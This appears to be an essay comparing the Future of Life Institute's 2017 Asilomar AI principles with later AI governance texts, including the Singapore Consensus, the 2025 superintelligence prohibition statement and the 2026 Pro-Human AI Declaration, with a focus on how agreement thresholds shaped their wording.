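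The biologists could probably be so precise partly because they were dealing with one family of laboratory techniques, whereas FLI wanted principles for a whole technology. A strong reason to agree probably helped too. Scientists had voluntarily paused some of this research, and many wanted to resume it, but failure to agree could have prolonged the pause. The statement therefore permitted research as well as restricting it. At FLI's conference, everyone could carry on as before if a principle failed.

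The third circumstance was outside pressure. On the evening before the vote, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation, which Fredrickson writes made them more determined to unite. A new committee of the US National Institutes of Health was also ready to use the result, and the day after the conference it adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. These rules had practical force that the 2017 principles never had, although Blue and Hogan criticise the meeting as a model for democratic policy.

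The Singapore Consensus makes specific proposals that require less of its contributors. It suggests that rival companies could share risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. This makes principle 5's call for cooperation more concrete. But the document leaves out AI policy, so a company could accept every research priority in it without delaying a product.

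Its organisers also built in a way to revise the text, which FLI's principles lack. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues updated the document in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, after a second meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. They made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a fourth main area, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report added ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving each agent only the access it needs. Bengio and colleagues concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

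The 2026 nuclear and biological principles include a test for deployment, which the 2017 list does not. Under them, new command-and-control systems for nuclear weapons should go into use only when they "are shown to decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use". Other passages are as vague as anything in the 2017 list, such as the call for monitoring that is "responsible and ethical". The secretariat did not need 90 per cent support for either passage, so the vagueness of the second must have another cause.

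### From a shared vision to a prohibition

FLI wrote its 2025 statement first and then asked who would support it, whereas in 2017 it had asked a group what its members could accept and used their answers to determine the list. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers would proceed safely and keep control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025.

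The two also had different aims. The 2017 conference was meant to discover whether the AI community had a shared vision, so a vote against a principle was useful evidence. The 2025 statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a vote against would be irrelevant to that purpose.

Suppose 80 of 150 people support a strong text and 70 reject it. Under FLI's 2017 rule, the text would fail by a wide margin, and the published list would not show that it had been considered. As an open statement, it would gain 80 signatures, and the count would not include the 70 refusals. The statement's own page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a panel on FLI's page of the 2017 principles gives 106,385. Neither figure is dated.

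The statement drew a varied group of signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who was one of FLI's guests in 2017. But they may have little in common beyond their support for the prohibition, and the text did not require them to agree on anything else.

A developer could claim to meet principle 23's standard of widely shared ideals and carry on. FLI's 2025 text is stricter because it makes agreement among scientists and the public a legal precondition for development. But it does not define either condition or set a threshold for agreement like the 90 per cent FLI used in 2017.

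Even supporters described the demand differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the press release for the launch (Hardin, 2026; FLI's website now dates it five months late), quotes Tegmark as saying that experts "want to ban" a race to superintelligence. It also quotes Stuart Russell, who wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". A text can therefore be open to different readings even when it doesn't have to pass a vote.

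FLI had also used this method before, collecting signatures for a ban on some autonomous weapons in 2015 and for a pause in AI training in 2023. After 2017, what FLI wanted to say about advanced AI changed more than its method did, and a petition let it speak without the consent of the companies building advanced AI.

### FLI's 2026 declaration

FLI has since drafted another list with invited guests, the 33-principle Pro-Human AI Declaration, which is the closest thing to a rerun of 2017. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the declaration's supporters wrote it in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the least popular position had 94 per cent support. It is not known whether FLI had set a threshold or dropped positions that scored lower, so selection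 may partly explain the high figure, as it did in 2017.

The declaration reuses several sentences from 2017 and changes others:

- **Failure transparency.** Principle 7 asks that people be able to find out why a system caused harm. The new version adds "as well as who is responsible".
- **Shared prosperity.** The new version keeps "shared broadly" but drops principle 15's reference to all of humanity.
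- **Self-improvement.** Principle 22 puts self-improving and self-replicating systems under strict controls. The declaration says designers must not give AI systems the ability to replicate or to improve themselves autonomously.
- **Penalties.** The 2017 list has none. The declaration wants criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or for certain systems aimed at children.

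These principles did not have to be mild to reach a high level of agreement, but the guests were different from those in 2017. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen that leaving out the AI industry was "a very deliberate design choice", because corporate interests tended to dominate such meetings. Unions, churches, parents' groups and campaigners took the places that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had filled in 2017. FLI's page for the meeting does list the head of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, so the exclusion did not cover every firm. Nine years of AI development had also changed opinions, and nobody can separate that effect from the effect of changing the guests. But FLI had left out many of the likeliest objectors before anyone discussed the wording, so it had less need to soften the principles to win agreement.

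The declaration also let one supporter record reservations. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, endorsed the declaration's spirit and published a supplementary statement asking for more on workers' rights and warning against treating AI adoption as inevitable. In 2017, Dan Weld's doubts about the wording of the Asilomar principles appeared only in an interview.

Every position in the declaration would have passed a 90 per cent rule in New Orleans, but none would have passed among the likely US voters FLI later polled. The most popular principle with those voters, that humanity must remain in control of AI, won 83 per cent agreement, according to Hardin. On a question with two options, FLI's page for the declaration reports that 80 per cent chose human control with strong oversight, 10 per cent chose fast, lightly regulated AI and 10 per cent were unsure. Leaving out the unsure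 raises support to 89 per cent, still just short of the 90 per cent required in 2017.
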